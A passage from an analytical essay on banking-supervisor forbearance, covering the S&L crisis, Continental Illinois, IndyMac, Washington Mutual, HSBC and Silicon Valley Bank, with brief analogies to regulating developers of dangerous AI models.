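DeGennaro and Thomson (1992), in *Capital Forbearance and Thrifts*, made a fairer comparison by starting with all 996 S&Ls that fell short of the capital standard at the end of 1979. They excluded 44 that closed or merged during 1980 and followed the other 952 until July 1992. Valuing each one's assets and debts at market interest rates, they estimated that closing every insolvent one in 1980 would have cost $8.4 billion. By 1992 regulators had closed 361 of them directly, at an estimated cost of $49.7 billion, or $20.3 billion when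 discounted to 1980 to allow for interest. Waiting had added about $12 billion to the cost in 1980 money. Even their highest estimate for prompt closure, $14.7 billion, was well below the $20.3 billion.

Their method leaves out some of the cost of delay, such as any cost from 103 S&Ls that merged into institutions that later failed. But it also assumes that regulators could have dealt with all 952 S&Ls by the end of 1980, when the FSLIC had only $6.5 billion. And closing S&Ls in 1980 looks wise partly because interest rates rose further after 1979, which no supervisor could have counted on.

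Kane and Yu avoided the timing problem by starting in 1985, when rates had already fallen. They valued every FSLIC-insured institution at market prices and asked what would have happened if regulators had sold, closed or recapitalized each one as soon as it became insolvent. At the end of 1985, 1,073 were insolvent and together owed $31.8 billion more than they owned. At the end of 1988, 705 were insolvent, but their combined shortfall had risen to $50.7 billion, even though regulators had just closed far more institutions than in earlier years.

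Kane and Yu's estimate of the cost of delay depends on how much it costs to dispose of a failed institution. If disposal cost only 0.5 percent of assets, the FSLIC could have cleared its backlog for about $50 billion in any of its last four years, and delay would appear to have cost almost nothing. At 1989 disposal costs, clearing the backlog that year would have cost $243 billion. Kane and Yu consider the lower estimate implausible. They consider the higher one unreasonable because regulators resolved only 37 cases in 1989, some of them exceptionally bad. They also charge 20 percent a year for the risk that the FSLIC bore in place of the owners, which adds about $35 billion over four years. That is a reasonable price for the risk, but it is an imputed cost that nobody actually paid.

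Kane and Yu found that putting off closures for a single year would have saved money about as often as it lost money, before counting the effects on other institutions. The losses came from renewing the delay year after year. George Benston and Mike Carhill used the same financial reports and inferred from the caution of many troubled S&Ls that waiting had benefited taxpayers, but a few very large losses can outweigh many modest recoveries.

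Kane and Yu also cite research by Rebel Cole, who found that S&Ls closed between 1980 and 1988 had been insolvent for about 18 months on average. Cole's figure measures how long closure was delayed, not how much more it cost than prompt closure would have. It probably understates the delay, since it relies on ordinary accounts, which recorded losses late, and leaves out insolvent S&Ls that were still open. Other researchers found that the longer an S&L had been insolvent, the more it cost to close. But high closure costs may partly explain the delays, since regulators would have had the most trouble finding buyers for the S&Ls in the worst condition.

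None of these estimates includes the harm to sound S&Ls or the wider economy. In 1987 sound S&Ls in Texas had to pay depositors about half a percentage point more interest than those elsewhere, because insolvent competitors were bidding for the same money. Thomson also cites an estimate that wasteful commercial building cost between $124 billion and $150 billion, and another, from the Congressional Budget Office, of $200 billion in lost national output during the 1980s. These figures overlap, so adding them would count some losses twice.

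Hundtofte tried to measure the wider damage by comparing states, using the share of each state's banking assets held by institutions that stayed open with less than 3 percent capital. Regulators might have been more lenient where the economy was already weak, which could make a simple comparison misleading. Hundtofte therefore used two differences between states that had little to do with economic conditions in the 1980s. One was whether a state had begun chartering savings banks long before the crisis, since those banks came under the better-funded FDIC. The other was how slowly regulators closed institutions in the rest of the state's Home Loan Bank district.

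States with more forbearance had a property boom followed by a deeper slump. House prices grew about 2.2 percentage points a year faster in a state at the 75th percentile of forbearance than in one at the 25th. After the policy ended in 1989, they grew about 4.5 points slower. After 1989, a one-standard-deviation increase in forbearance was also associated with roughly one percentage point less economic growth a year. The results held up when Hundtofte compared incomes in counties on either side of state borders.

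However, the FDIC also restrained the growth of weak savings banks, so comparing it with the FSLIC partly measures the effect of better supervision as well as that of delay. Comparing districts removes the difference in insurer, but a district that was slow to close S&Ls may also have examined them badly.

### Lincoln Savings

At Lincoln Savings, in Irvine, California, the examiners wanted to act, but their superiors in Washington stopped them. Charles Keating, a property developer, bought Lincoln in 1984 and quickly made it five times larger. A March 1986 examination report found that it had put $1.2 billion into direct investments such as land and shares, about twice what the rules allowed. FDIC staff later reviewed the report for their chairman, William Seidman. Seidman (1989) told Congress in *Lincoln Savings and Loan Association of California* that his staff would have sought an immediate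 order to stop the hazardous operations.

Senators Alan Cranston, Dennis DeConcini, John Glenn, John McCain and Donald Riegle met the San Francisco examiners on April 9, 1987. According to Time's *The Keating Five*, Keating had raised or given close to $1.4 million for them. In May the San Francisco regulators recommended that the government seize Lincoln anyway. Danny Wall, who became chairman of the Bank Board in July, rejected the recommendation. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Seizes Irvine S&L, Ousts Its Management* (1989) reported that Wall also barred the San Francisco office from acting and ordered a new examination from Washington.

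In that examination, in July 1988, examiners classified $800 million of Lincoln's assets as troubled, up from $47 million in March 1986. The Bank Board seized Lincoln in April 1989, 23 months after the recommendation, and the FDIC found it insolvent by about $800 million. Seidman expected a final loss of $1.5 billion to $2 billion. The Los Angeles Times (1991) put the cost to taxpayers at $2.6 billion.

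The senators' role in the delay is less clear than the aftermath suggests. They did not deter the examiners, who recommended seizure a month after the meeting. Wall admitted mistakes but told Congress that "no political figure influenced my decision" (*No Political Influence in Lincoln Decision, Wall Says*, Los Angeles Times). The Senate Ethics Committee reprimanded Cranston and criticized the judgment of the other four.

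Henry Gonzalez, who chaired the House Banking Committee, said that the delay alone could cost taxpayers more than $2 billion. That estimate is almost certainly too high, because much of the money was already in bad investments by May 1987. Lincoln had bought nearly all its Texas and Colorado property in late 1984 and 1985, and its Arizona property between 1985 and 1987. An order in 1986 to stop buying might have saved more than the seizure that Wall refused.

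Lincoln Savings still met its official capital requirement when examiners visited in 1988. The case for seizing it in 1987 therefore had to be based on its risky conduct. A case for halting a dangerous AI model would also have to be based on the model's conduct.

### Were interest rates and deregulation to blame?

Interest rates caused very large losses before delay could add much to them. Kane put the FSLIC's unrecorded losses at about $100 billion as early as 1982, and a former chairman of the Bank Board later gave Congress the same figure. That figure is four times the national commission's estimate, largely because the commission counted only S&Ls that were already insolvent on their books and assumed that each owed 10 percent more than its tangible assets. If Kane was right, most of the eventual cost had already been incurred before the worst lending began.

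But those losses reflected very high interest rates, which then fell. Mortgages regained value, and the industry made a profit in 1983. New losses followed, and by 1987, Thomson writes, bad assets, especially property in the Southwest, accounted for virtually all of the remaining problem. DeGennaro and Thomson point out that the government could have profited from falling rates by taking over the insolvent S&Ls and selling them after they recovered. Instead, it left them with their owners, who got the gains while the government bore the losses.

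The losses from deregulation are harder to separate from the losses from delay. Laws passed in 1980 and 1982 let S&Ls lend developers the full appraised value of a project, and raised deposit insurance from $40,000 to $100,000 per account. California, Florida and Texas gave their S&Ls even more freedom. An S&L could hide a bad construction loan for years by lending the borrower the money for interest and fees. On a two-year loan of $1 million, it might add $240,000 of interest and a $40,000 fee to the amount borrowed, pay itself from the loan and report the fee as income at once. Even a well-capitalized lender could lose money this way, and commercial banks in the same regions did.

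Still, an insolvent S&L had more reason to use these freedoms to take risks that might make it solvent again. S&Ls that were insolvent when measured by tangible capital held 35 percent of the industry's assets in 1983, and the Bank Board let them grow along with the rest. The industry's assets rose by 56 percent in three years. In the Home Loan Bank district that included Texas, the number of examinations fell by a third when the district's office moved from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983 and stayed low for the next two years.

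The same interest rates had hit the savings banks under the FDIC, so they offer a partial test. The FDIC also used net-worth certificates and left some weak institutions open, but it had the money to close others and restricted the growth of those it helped. Some still failed later, at a cost the FDIC describes as small compared with that of the S&Ls. The FDIC is judging its own record, and the savings banks were a smaller group in fewer states. Even so, their experience suggests that leaving weak institutions open cost much less when the supervisor restricted their growth.

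## How did supervisors treat the largest institutions in 2008 and after?

Few of the S&Ls that supervisors left open in the 1980s were large enough that closing them would have endangered other institutions. With a very large bank, supervisors also had to worry about contagion. In 1984, after a run on Continental Illinois, then the country's seventh-largest bank, American officials said openly for the first time that some banks were too large to let fail.

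### Continental Illinois

Between 1976 and 1981, Continental more than doubled its assets to $45 billion by lending aggressively to businesses, including many oil and gas companies. It was also one of the most profitable large banks in the country, which made supervisors reluctant to restrain it. The FDIC's *Continental Illinois and "Too Big to Fail"* quotes Charles Partee, a Federal Reserve governor, who thought holding back a bank with good profits was "just not going to be acceptable."

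Penn Square, a small Oklahoma bank, failed in July 1982 after making billions of dollars in speculative energy loans. Continental had bought $1 billion of them. Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker and Comptroller of the Currency C. T. Conover advised Continental's directors to change its management and lending. FDIC chairman William Isaac recalled that the directors told them this would be the end of the bank "and you will be to blame." The supervisors did not force the changes. Continental signed a formal agreement in 1983 to improve its lending and funding, but it kept its top managers and continued to pay dividends.

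The directors had spelled out the risk that a supervisor weighs, warning that if Volcker and Conover gave the order and the bank collapsed, everyone would know whom to blame. It is less certain that their restraint did much harm, because the Federal Reserve's general counsel thought that most of the damage had been done by the time Penn Square failed.

Continental depended on large short-term deposits from other banks and foreign investors, many of which exceeded the insurance limit. Marketplace's *The history of too big to fail* (2023) draws a parallel with Silicon Valley Bank, where many deposits also exceeded the limit in 2023. Rumors of bankruptcy started a run on Continental in May 1984. The FDIC and a group of banks provided $2 billion, and the FDIC promised to protect every depositor and general creditor in full. In July the FDIC took over $4.5 billion of bad loans and put in $1 billion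 of capital, which gave it 80 percent of the company. The top managers and directors lost their jobs, and the shareholders lost nearly everything. The rescue cost the FDIC about $1.1 billion.

The FDIC justified the rescue by pointing to the nearly 2,300 banks that had money in Continental. It counted 66 with more than their entire capital there, and another 113 with at least half. Staff of the House Banking Committee objected that these figures ignored deposit insurance and the money that creditors would recover. For example, a bank with $10 million of capital and $12 million in Continental would lose $1.2 million if it eventually got back 90 cents on the dollar, a painful loss that would still leave most of its capital intact. Isaac replied that small banks would still have lost more than $1 billion, and that their money would have been frozen during a long liquidation.

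The FDIC also feared for other large banks. A week after it announced the first rescue package, rumors of funding problems at Manufacturers Hanover drove that bank's shares down 11 percent in a day. But according to Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois*, researchers have found generally weak evidence in bank share prices that investors expected contagion. Investors may have stayed calm because they expected a rescue, so these prices cannot show what would have happened without one.

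Conover told Congress that supervisors had no way to liquidate any of the 11 largest banks and pay off only the insured depositors. In 1991 Congress tried to limit such rescues by requiring the FDIC to choose the cheapest way of handling a failed bank. The law included a systemic risk exception, which lets the authorities protect more creditors. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board must recommend using the exception, and the Treasury secretary must approve it after consulting the president.

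### IndyMac

Supervisors were also lenient with institutions they did not consider systemically important. One was IndyMac, a California mortgage lender under the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which took over supervision of S&Ls in 1989.

In May 2008, IndyMac's auditor proposed corrections that would have pushed the bank's capital ratio for the end of March below 10 percent, the minimum for a "well-capitalized" bank. IndyMac would then have needed the FDIC's permission to accept brokered deposits, which brokers gather from savers and place with banks. On May 9, IndyMac's parent company paid it $50 million. The same day, the western regional director of the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) agreed by telephone that IndyMac could record $18 million of this as if it had arrived by March 31. The auditor accepted the entry only because the OTS had approved it, according to the Treasury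 Office of Inspector General's *OTS Involvement With Backdated Capital Contributions by Thrifts* (2009).

Phillips and Holzer note in *Regulator Let IndyMac Backdate Infusion* that the director, Darrel Dochow, had already been a controversial figure in the savings-and-loan crisis. The inspector general found that five other institutions had also backdated capital. The OTS's senior deputy director had ordered the backdating in one case, and the OTS made only one of the five institutions reverse the entry.

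The OTS took no formal enforcement action against IndyMac until early July, according to ProPublica's *IndyMac Exposes Rift Between Regulators*, and closed it on July 11. The FDIC expected to lose $10.7 billion. Backdating can explain little of that loss, since it made the bank look healthier for only two months. The OTS's longer delay in responding to inflated appraisals and lax lending mattered more. The inspector general concluded that it should have acted on them two years earlier, according to the ABA Journal's *Feds Ignored Loan Problems at Failing IndyMac, Treasury Report Says*.

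### Washington Mutual

The OTS also supervised Washington Mutual (WaMu), which had about ten times IndyMac's assets. From 2003 to 2008, OTS examiners recorded 545 findings there, many about careless mortgage lending. In 2007 they noted that WaMu had the equivalent of 14 full-time employees overseeing more than 34,000 outside mortgage brokers. Yet the OTS never took formal enforcement action, according to the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010). Until February 2008, the OTS gave WaMu a supervisory rating of 2 on a confidential scale from 1 (sound) to 5 (near failure). Examiners told the inspectors that a lower rating would have been hard to justify while WaMu was making money and its borrowers were paying. The OTS's guidance warned examiners against relying on profits in this way.

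When the OTS did act, it let WaMu soften the terms. In March 2008 it asked WaMu's board to pass a resolution addressing the bank's problems, and a WaMu employee drafted it. Two OTS managers objected that the draft required no specific corrections, but the regional director accepted it. A draft of a second agreement required an outside review of the board's oversight, but the OTS dropped that requirement in August at WaMu's request. The OTS signed the agreement on September 7 and closed the bank 18 days later.

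The OTS got its funding from fees paid by the institutions it supervised. WaMu paid at least $30 million a year, or 12 to 15 percent of the agency's revenue, according to The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision*. Senator Carl Levin, who led a Senate investigation, cited evidence that the OTS considered its relationship with WaMu "collaborative," American Banker's *Wamu Policing Slammed; Levin Blames OTS Execs* reported.

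The fees fit Kane's account of officials who protect their own interests, but they cannot be the whole explanation. The FDIC received no insurance premiums from WaMu between 2003 and 2006, yet it still agreed with the OTS's rating. The table shows that the FDIC's own assessments of the risk to the insurance fund were getting worse.

| Date | FDIC's assessment (A is lowest risk, E highest) | OTS rating (1 is best, 5 worst) |
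|---|---|---|
| January 2003 | B | 2 |
| July 2004 | B/C | 2 |
| June 2007 | C | 2 |
| March 2008 | D | 3 |
| June 2008 | E | 3 |

The FDIC and the Office of Thrift Supervision had ample evidence of reckless lending at Washington Mutual (WaMu), but they waited for losses to appear in its accounts. FDIC examiners explained that WaMu's risks had not yet produced losses. WaMu remained officially well capitalized until it failed, so it never triggered prompt corrective action, the 1991 rule that ties sanctions to falling capital ratios.

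The OTS's dependence on fees may better explain why it limited the FDIC's access to WaMu. In 2006 the OTS refused for two months to let additional FDIC examiners into the bank. In 2007 it admitted them but withheld the files on home loans. Under an agreement between the agencies, the FDIC had to show that a bank was at high risk before it could get the information it needed to measure that risk.

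By the summer of 2008, the FDIC believed that WaMu needed another $5 billion of capital and deserved a supervisory rating of 4, on a scale where 5 is the worst. The OTS insisted on a 3 until September 18, a week before the bank failed. The FDIC could have taken enforcement action itself, but the procedure was slow. It also had reason to fear a closure, because it estimated that liquidating WaMu would cost $41.5 billion, enough to empty the deposit insurance fund.

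JPMorgan Chase bought WaMu on September 25 at no cost to the deposit insurance fund. Supervisors could close a very large bank cheaply if they had a willing buyer. The sale still caused harm, since many of WaMu's bondholders lost money and depositors withdrew billions from Wachovia, another large bank, the next day.

John Reich, the former head of the OTS, blamed WaMu's failure on a $16.4 billion run that followed the collapse of Lehman Brothers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WaMu failed because of run on bank, former regulatory chief says*. The inspectors agreed that the run forced the closure, but thought WaMu's bad loans would eventually have used up its capital. They conceded that nobody could know whether tougher action in 2006 or 2007 would have saved the bank.

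### Lehman Brothers and Citigroup

Lehman Brothers, an investment bank with $639 billion in assets, filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008, after officials failed to find a buyer and declined to rescue it. Lehman did not rely on insured deposits, and the FDIC had no power to take over the parent company and keep it running. Federal Reserve officials said they could not legally lend to Lehman because it lacked adequate collateral. Critics reply that the Fed could have lent legally but that officials were reluctant to pay for another unpopular rescue.

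The harm spread quickly through money market funds, which many investors considered as safe as bank accounts. One of them, the Reserve Primary Fund, held $785 million of Lehman's debt. On September 16 it announced that its shares, which investors expected to stay at a dollar, were worth 97 cents. Investors then pulled hundreds of billions of dollars out of similar funds. Those funds had been making loans to companies that lasted only days or weeks, so companies with no connection to Lehman suddenly had trouble borrowing. On September 19 the Treasury promised to guarantee money market funds.

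Some of the damage that followed Lehman's failure had other causes. The insurer AIG was already in trouble because it had guaranteed mortgage securities, and many banks had made bad loans. Lehman's failure is also a poor guide to what happens when a supervisor closes a firm in an orderly way, because Lehman went bankrupt with little preparation and no receiver to keep its business going.

Lehman's bankruptcy in September 2008 made officials less willing to risk another large failure. The Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion the next day, and in early October Congress authorized $700 billion to support the financial system. Citigroup, with about $2 trillion in assets, received $25 billion that month. When its share price collapsed in November, the government used the systemic risk exception to add $20 billion and agreed to share losses on about $300 billion of its assets.

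WaMu's shareholders lost almost everything, while Citigroup's shareholders kept part of their company and its chief executive kept his job. Citigroup was more than six times as large as WaMu, and few banks could have bought it, especially in a crisis. That fits Acharya and Yorulmazer's account, in which a shortage of healthy buyers makes closure more expensive. The Treasury eventually made about $12 billion on its Citigroup investment, but that profit does not prove that the rescue was worth the risk in 2008.

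Officials had seen in Lehman's collapse what could go wrong if they let a large firm fail, but they had no equally vivid example of the harm from keeping one open. In 2010, Congress tried to make future failures less frightening by requiring the largest banks to plan for their own orderly closure. The Atlanta Fed's *Notes from the Vault* discusses this change in light of Continental.

### What delay cost at smaller banks

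Most of the banks that failed after 2007 were small, so fear of contagion is a weak explanation for leaving them open. In *When time is not on our side*, Cole and White (2017) estimated how much delay cost at 433 commercial banks that supervisors closed between 2007 and 2014. They compared what happened with what would have happened if supervisors had written down each bank's bad assets by standard percentages, then closed any bank whose remaining capital was below 2 percent of assets.

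Suppose a bank reports $100 of assets and $4 of capital, but borrowers have stopped paying on $8 of its loans. Its reported capital is twice the 2 percent minimum. If Cole and White's rule cuts the value of those loans by half, the bank has no capital left and closes at once. The 433 banks reached the rule's threshold for closure an average of 12 to 18 months before they actually closed, according to *Close failing banks before they cost US billions of dollars, says study* (2017), a Florida Atlantic University press release. Closing them at that point could have saved the FDIC as much as $18.5 billion of the $49.8 billion it expected to lose.

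The average expected loss was about $115 million per bank, roughly a hundredth of the loss at IndyMac. The estimate excludes 77 savings institutions that closed in the same years and accounted for another $27.7 billion in losses. It therefore measures ordinary delay at commercial banks and can't show whether supervisors were right to spare Citigroup.

Cole and White estimate that delay accounted for at most 37 percent of the cost of bank failures, compared with nearly 60 percent in DeGennaro and Thomson's study of S&Ls. Prompt corrective action may have helped reduce that share, although the two studies used different methods. Cole and White's rule relied on figures that banks had already published, so supervisors could have applied it at the time. But the estimate covers only banks that eventually closed, and the same rule might also have closed some that recovered. Supervisors would also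 have had to find buyers for many of the failed banks earlier in the crisis, when healthy banks were cautious.

Congress abolished the OTS in the 2010 reforms and moved its institutions to stricter supervisors. Granja and Leuz, in *The Death of a Regulator*, found that these institutions then increased their lending to small businesses by roughly 10 percent on average. Most of the increase came from well-capitalized banks, especially those that changed how they were run, apparently because stricter supervision pushed them to fix bad management. This is evidence against the claim, often made by defenders of leniency, that strict supervision makes banks lend less. The evidence is less informative about weak banks, whose borrowers might still suffer if a supervisor closed them.

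### HSBC

The HSBC case is the closest banking parallel to sparing a profitable AI developer that has a dangerous model. The bank was solvent, and its conduct mainly harmed outsiders. From 2006 to 2009, its American subsidiary failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC Mexico. Drug traffickers laundered at least $881 million through the subsidiary. Other parts of HSBC had helped customers in Iran, Sudan and other countries under American sanctions hide their identities, which let about $660 million in prohibited payments pass through American banks.

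The most detailed account of what happened next is the House Financial Services Committee Republican staff's *Too Big to Jail* (2016), which draws on internal Treasury emails. The Justice Department's money-laundering section recommended seeking a guilty plea. On a call on September 4, 2012, the section's chief told other agencies, including Britain's bank supervisor, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), that the department was considering one. Six days later George Osborne, the British finance minister, wrote to the chairman of the Federal Reserve, copying the Treasury secretary. He warned that prosecuting a systemically important bank could cause contagion, with serious consequences for Europe and Asia.

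On September 11 the agencies discussed what might follow a guilty plea by HSBC. The Comptroller of the Currency would have to decide whether to hold a hearing on revoking the license of HSBC's American bank, and the Comptroller's staff could not rule one out. Without the license, HSBC might be unable to process dollar payments for customers and other banks around the world. The FSA called HSBC the second most systemically important bank in the world and said that even the threat of revocation could cause a "global financial disaster." It asked the agencies to prepare contingency plans before prosecuting, but did not argue outright against prosecution.

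The prosecutors then stopped joining the agencies' regular calls. On November 7, Attorney General Eric Holder and other officials met HSBC's executives and offered a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file charges but drop them later if the company keeps its promises. The offer was supposedly final, with a deadline of November 14, but HSBC negotiated for another four weeks. Under the draft, for example, executives would have lost their entire bonus for the year if they failed on compliance, but the final version covered only senior executives and stated that they "could" lose it. On December 11, HSBC admitted the violations and agreed to pay $1.92 billion, and prosecutors charged no executives.

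Competition between regulators sped up the HSBC settlement but did not make it tougher. A New York State regulator had settled with another British bank, Standard Chartered, that August, before the federal agencies were ready, and they did not want that to happen again. The Treasury's sanctions office accepted the $375 million figure that prosecutors had already given HSBC, although the office's lawyers still lacked information about many of the payments.

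Attorney General Eric Holder told senators in March 2013 that some banks had become so large that "it does become difficult for us to prosecute them." In May, he told the House that banks were not too big to jail and that prosecutors would bring any case they could prove. He later said legal and factual obstacles were why bank executives weren't prosecuted after the financial crisis, according to The Intercept's *Eric Holder's Longtime Excuse for Not Prosecuting Banks Just Crashed and Burned* (2016). That explanation is more plausible for individual executives, whose intent prosecutors would have to prove, than for HSBC, which admitted the facts.

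The House staff concluded that Holder and other leaders overruled the recommendation because they feared for the financial system. The sequence of events and Holder's first testimony support this. But the staff worked for one party, the full committee never adopted their report, and the Justice Department gave them no records of its own deliberations. The emails show what Treasury officials heard from prosecutors but do not prove why the department decided as it did.

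The staff's account also includes no estimate of the harm a prosecution of HSBC would have done. The Justice Department had asked the Treasury for guidance, but David Cohen, a senior Treasury official, testified that the Treasury could not offer a meaningful assessment. The strongest warnings came from the British government and HSBC's supervisor, the FSA, which both had reasons to protect a British bank. Daniel Tarullo, then a Federal Reserve governor, privately complained that the FSA was going easy on enforcement at the industry's request.

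The feared disaster also depended on whether American officials revoked HSBC's license. The Comptroller could have punished the bank in another way, perhaps by limiting its growth, as the Federal Reserve did with Wells Fargo in 2018. In 2014, Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to American criminal charges. Regulators let both keep operating in the United States, and no financial crisis followed. Markets were calmer by then, but the two cases suggest that officials could have prosecuted HSBC if they had first agreed on what would happen to its license.

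## Why were known problems at Silicon Valley Bank not corrected before the run?

Regulators did not class Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) as systemically important, so fear of contagion, which may explain why officials spared HSBC, explains little about why SVB's problems went uncorrected. Examiners had recorded dozens of faults at SVB by the time it failed on March 10, 2023, but the enforcement agreement meant to make the bank fix them was still a draft.

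### Growth and hidden losses

SVB served technology start-ups and the venture capital funds that backed them. When investors put large sums into start-ups in 2020 and 2021, the companies deposited the money at SVB. The group's assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021, according to the *Key Takeaways* of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review. About 94 percent of the deposits were uninsured, compared with 41 percent on average at other large banks.

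SVB put much of this money into long-term mortgage securities backed by the government. These were unlikely to default, but they lost value when interest rates rose, as the S&Ls' mortgages had. The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* reports that at the end of 2022, SVB had about $91 billion of securities that it planned to hold until they were repaid, with an average duration of 6.2 years. At that duration, a one-point rise in interest rates would cut their value by roughly 6.2 percent, or $5.6 billion, and a three-point rise would cut it by roughly $17 billion.

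Accounting rules let SVB keep these securities on its books at their original cost, so its main capital ratio was 12 percent, above the 10 percent average for large banks. But a later outside review, described in Times of Oman's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026), found that SVB's unrecorded losses exceeded its capital. Prompt corrective action depends on reported capital, so it never applied.

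SVB's managers also made the danger harder to see. In April 2022, the bank's model showed that SVB had exceeded its limit for interest-rate risk. The managers changed the model's assumption about how long depositors would stay rather than reducing the risk. They also removed hedges that would have paid out as rates rose.

### What examiners found, and when

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2021 | Examiners give SVB a supervisory rating of 2, with a 1 (the best score) for liquidity |
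| November 2021 | They issue six findings on liquidity, including faults in its stress tests and emergency funding plan |
| May 2022 | They find the board, risk management and internal audit ineffective |
| July 2022 | Stricter liquidity rules begin to apply, and SVB repeatedly fails its own stress tests |
| August 2022 | Examiners lower the overall rating to 3, the first downgrade in over five years, and plan an enforcement agreement |
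| November 2022 | They issue their first formal finding on interest-rate risk |
| December 2022 | A staff memo warns that clients have moved out a net $49 billion during the year |
| February 2023 | Staff name SVB in a briefing to the Federal Reserve Board on rising interest rates |
| March 8, 2023 | SVB announces a $1.8 billion loss on securities and a plan to raise capital |
| March 9, 2023 | Depositors withdraw about $42 billion |
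| March 10, 2023 | California closes the bank |

A finding, formally a "matter requiring attention," is a written notice that a bank must fix a fault. SVB had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. In the full, dated list that the Federal Reserve published, 12 of the findings required immediate action and 15 had been open for more than 16 months. Thirteen concerned technology or data security, six concerned liquidity, and one concerned interest rates.

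### A run that left no time

Bank supervision usually works in stages. Examiners issue a finding, the bank proposes a remedy, and examiners return to check it. If the fault remains, the supervisor can lower the bank's rating, negotiate an agreement and finally issue an order. Each stage can take months, and at SVB supervisors had spent more than seven on the agreement alone.

The run took two days. Depositors withdrew $42 billion on the first day, and the next morning SVB expected them to ask for another $100 billion. Together, these amounts were roughly 85 percent of its deposits. Wachovia, by comparison, lost about $10 billion over eight days in 2008. SVB did not test its ability to borrow from the Federal Reserve in 2022, and it didn't have the necessary collateral in place.

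Delay mostly let losses grow at the S&Ls, but at a bank like SVB it also risked sudden failure. Suppose such a bank has a 3 percent chance of a run in any month. If a supervisor needs seven months to complete an agreement, the chance that a run comes first is about 19 percent. Over the 16 months between SVB's liquidity findings and its failure, the chance would be about 39 percent. Supervisors could do little once the run had begun, so they needed to correct the problems in 2021 or 2022.

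### Why supervisors waited

In the autumn of 2021, a new team at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco considered rating SVB's governance deficient. But another team had rated the bank satisfactory a few months earlier, and officials decided they did not yet have enough evidence to reverse that judgment. The bank received the lower rating in August 2022. A deficient rating normally leads to an enforcement agreement, so delaying the rating also delayed the agreement.

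The San Francisco Fed had the formal power to set SVB's ratings, but in practice it sought agreement from Federal Reserve Board staff in Washington. Those staff also graded the San Francisco Fed's supervision of large banks, and rated it "Strong" for 2022. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* describes a "too deliberative" approach in which supervisors kept gathering evidence while the bank deteriorated. The reviewers found no unethical behavior.

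The Federal Reserve later hired the consulting firm Starling to re-examine the failure. Michelle Bowman, who took charge of the Fed's bank supervision in 2025, announced Starling's first findings in September 2026. Liezel Once reported in *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (2026) that supervisors knew or should have known about SVB's weaknesses by March 2022, but examiners thought it personally safer to do nothing than to act and be wrong. This resembles the blame calculation described earlier, without the hope of a job in banking that Kane emphasized. An examiner who pushed for a downgrade would have had to defend it to many colleagues, whereas if everyone waited, they would share the blame for a later failure.

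Starling's second set of findings put more weight on the division of power between Washington and the regional Reserve Banks. Staff had taken substantial action, but it did not fix the problems, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026). Of four officials who had led supervision, three described their authority as that of an executive, and the fourth described a federation.

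Whether deregulation also caused the delay is politically disputed. In 2018 Congress relaxed the rules for midsize banks, and the Federal Reserve raised the threshold for its stricter supervision from $50 billion of assets to $100 billion, which delayed that supervision of SVB by at least three years. The April 2023 review, led by Bowman's predecessor Michael Barr, estimated that under the old rules SVB would have been about 9 percent short of the easily sold assets it needed in December 2022. Staff also told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before acting, though no written policy required this. In 2021, for example, they told SVB to expect an enforcement agreement about its technology, then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not support it.

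Starling rejected this explanation. Bowman pointed out that Randal Quarles, who led supervision during the changes, left that post in October 2021, before SVB's weaknesses became most apparent. But staff could easily have kept the habits they learned under Quarles. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Democratic senators objected that Starling had ties to Quarles and that Bowman had voted for the changes. The Federal Reserve has not released Starling's full report, and the first findings mainly reassessed earlier government reviews, according to Campbell's *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (2026).

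The dates suggest that both sides are partly right. Looser rules help explain why SVB tripled in size before anyone examined it as a large bank. They explain less of what happened after February 2021, when SVB moved to the stricter group and a larger team began to find serious faults. Davis Polk's *Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2023) notes that the Federal Reserve's inspector general blamed the relaxed rules for weaker supervision only while SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. Davis Polk is a law firm with many bank clients, but its reading fits this timeline.

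Scheduled supervision hours at SVB fell by more than 40 percent from 2017 to 2020, partly because of the pandemic, while the bank was growing quickly. The supervisory team then expanded from about eight people to a planned 20. A shortage of examiners could have delayed the discovery of SVB's problems, but it cannot explain why officials postponed a downgrade that examiners had already proposed.

Bowman has also argued that examiners focused too much on process and too little on financial risk. The findings partly support this, since 13 were about technology and data and only one was about interest rates. But the six liquidity findings were also about process, such as how SVB designed its stress tests and sorted its deposits, and they directly addressed the weakness that destroyed the bank.

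Finally, examiners misjudged some of the risks. One of their standard measures treated large uninsured accounts as a stable source of money. They also did not consider interest rates a serious risk until late 2022, after SVB's managers had reversed a forecast that higher rates would raise the bank's income.

### Which of these failures were forbearance?

A supervisor who overlooks a danger is not forbearing, under the definition used here. The table applies that test to the main episodes.

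| Episode | Was it forbearance? |
|---|---|
| Examiners gave SVB the top liquidity rating in May 2021 | No. They thought its deposits were stable |
| Congress and the Federal Reserve raised the size thresholds | No. They changed the rules, so there was no breach to overlook |
| Examiners noted weak control of interest-rate risk from 2020 but issued no finding until November 2022 | Borderline. They saw the weakness but thought it minor |
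| Staff dropped the technology agreement in 2021 | Yes. They had already decided that SVB needed it |
| Officials postponed the governance downgrade in 2021 | Yes, although they sincerely wanted more evidence |
| Supervisors treated SVB's failed stress tests in 2022 as an "operational" matter | Yes, unless they misread the rule. The shortfall broke a federal regulation |

Cobos, who limited forbearance to deliberate policy, would probably have excluded all six. Federal Reserve officials made a series of separate decisions to wait, each of which looked reasonable at the time, but nobody there decided to be lenient with SVB.

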